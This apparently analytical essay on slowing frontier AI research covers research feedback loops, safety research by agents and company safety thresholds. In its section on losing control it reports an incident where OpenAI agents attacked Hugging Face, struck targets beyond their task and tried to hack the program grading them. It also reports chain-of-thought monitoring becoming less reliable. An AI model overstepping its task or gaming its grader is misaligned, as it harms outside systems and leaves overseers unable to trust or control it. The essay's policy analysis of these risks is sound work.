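*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. Under liability, companies pay for the harm their products cause but do not need approval in advance. This suits harms that a court can trace and a company can afford. It gives too little protection against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody may be able to sue if people have lost control of the system. Sacks thinks such fears are overblown and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that they were "becoming a panic".

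Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially with the leading company in charge. The November plan would partly answer this objection by giving the government the final say on training and releases. But Anthropic would still have supplied the outline, and officials would need enough expertise of their own to disagree with it. Officials may also be unwilling to follow Anthropic's advice, since Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders.

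A slowdown could also help China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not also wait, a five-month delay could use up most of a six-month lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports to China to preserve the lead, and considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Does faster research feed on itself?

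The safety argument for these proposals has four steps:

1. Coding agents speed up AI research.
2. The better models that result speed it up further.
3. Safety research and human review do not keep up.
4. The risk that people lose control of AI systems therefore grows.

Limits on computing power and judgement are the main reasons to doubt that agents speed up research much. Pachocki himself attributes progress mainly to more computing power, and observes that important new algorithms tend to come from those who have the most of it. Researchers at OpenAI also complained about their agents' judgement. But METR's October estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate already reflects both limits, because METR looked at the models that the research produced. Agents are very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, the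 only company the estimate covers, but by how much is uncertain.

The process may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose one generation of model takes six months to develop, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, so progress slows even though the models keep getting better.

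Nobody has measured these two numbers well enough to know which case is more accurate. METR's time horizons now double in about half the time they used to, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but it found no clear acceleration in its study of seven public research problems. Current evidence supports at least a temporary feedback effect. Pachocki has "a strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can't check those results.

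Slow adoption elsewhere is a weaker objection, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the amount of finished work rose much less than the amount of code, and AI may take years to change the wider economy. Slow adoption could still hold AI companies back indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for their chips.

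### Whether safety work keeps up

Much of the evidence for this step concerns human review. People at Anthropic already read only a tiny share of the agent conversations that its automatic system flags, and reviewers at ordinary software firms have a growing queue. More agents will add to the reviewers' work unless companies find ways to check what agents produce without people reading it.

OpenAI's main way of doing so has been to monitor its models' written reasoning. In training, the company rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. According to Pachocki, this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit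 progress. If companies hold models back until they can monitor them, safety work will keep up by definition, but competition gives each company a reason not to wait.

Pachocki also gives the best argument against slowing down, which is that people will need powerful, aligned models to defend computer systems against other AI. Safety methods have often come from general progress, and he reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a long delay could also hold back some safety work. The proposed laws are meant to avoid this by exempting safety work or stopping short of a pause.

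Losing control is the most speculative step. Amodei bases his concern on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

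One incident can't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the forecast is Amodei's own. Pachocki notes that the agents did respect one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The argument therefore supports preparing for faster progress more strongly than it supports predicting disaster within a year.

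### Agents that do safety research

If agents speed up safety research as much as other research, the gap between the two need not grow. Anthropic tested this possibility in an April 2026 project where its agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. This is the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they have to train models more capable than themselves.

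Researchers score a method by how much of a performance gap it recovers:

share recovered = (S − W) / (B − W)

The gap is the difference between the weak teacher's score and the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. When the strong model learned from the weak teacher instead, two human researchers' method recovered 23% of this gap, and the agents' method recovered 97%. If the weak teacher scored 60 and the strong model scored 80 after learning from correct answers, the strong model would score 64.6 with the researchers' method and 79.4 with the agents' method.

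This is a large difference on a real safety problem, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Agents do best under these conditions, and many other safety questions have no such score. For instance, Pachocki wants future models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are watching, and no quick test can establish that they do. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models, possibly because the agents had found methods that suited the models and data in the experiment.

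Safety research could therefore speed up and still fall behind research that makes models more capable. Suppose agents speed up work with a clear score tenfold and leave all other work unchanged. If such work makes up half of safety research, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8 times. If it makes up 80% of capabilities research, that research speeds up 3.6 times. These shares are invented, and a company could offset the difference by assigning more agents and chips to safety. The April project makes it likely that agents can help with safety research, but it gives no reason to expect them to close the gap unless a company assigns those extra resources.

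### The companies' own thresholds

Pachocki wants to turn the companies' existing safety frameworks into mandatory standards. Those frameworks already include thresholds for AI research automation. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025:

| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause | Anthropic has to address the danger in its risk report |
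| OpenAI, "High" | Help worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster than it was historically | Stronger security and a safety review |
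| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

A company researching at three times its old pace would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's "Critical" one. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with unchanged computing power needs a researcher uplift of 3.5 to double its pace and about 19 to reach five times its pace. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it has to decide what "substantially" means.

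Only OpenAI's higher threshold requires development to stop. The lower thresholds mostly require better security, which makes a model harder to steal but does not slow the research it is used for. Amodei's waiting period would apply much earlier, as soon as a company had a significantly more capable model. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company in a race, but one careless competitor could then weaken safeguards at other companies. A legal standard would remove this reason for adjusting requirements, at least in the countries that adopted it.

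### Ordinary use of coding assistants

None of the proposals would forbid programmers to use coding assistants or require a licence to use them. Amodei's outline places duties on frontier developers, and the waiting period covers research that makes future models more capable. An online shop could still use its agent to repair discount codes, and an Anthropic engineer could still use one to work on the company's website.

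However, programmers might have to wait longer for new models. According to Parekh, Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. A law that let officials block deployment could cause further delays. Existing products would normally remain available, but governments can interrupt access to those too. In June, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026).

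The boundary between AI research and other software work is hardest to draw inside AI companies, where the same agent may repair both a billing page and a training program. To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know what each piece of code was for, and some code serves both purposes. The company could instead block the new model from the systems that hold its training code, which would be easier to verify. But researchers would probably switch to the previous model, as they did at OpenAI when it restricted Astra, and continue much of their work.
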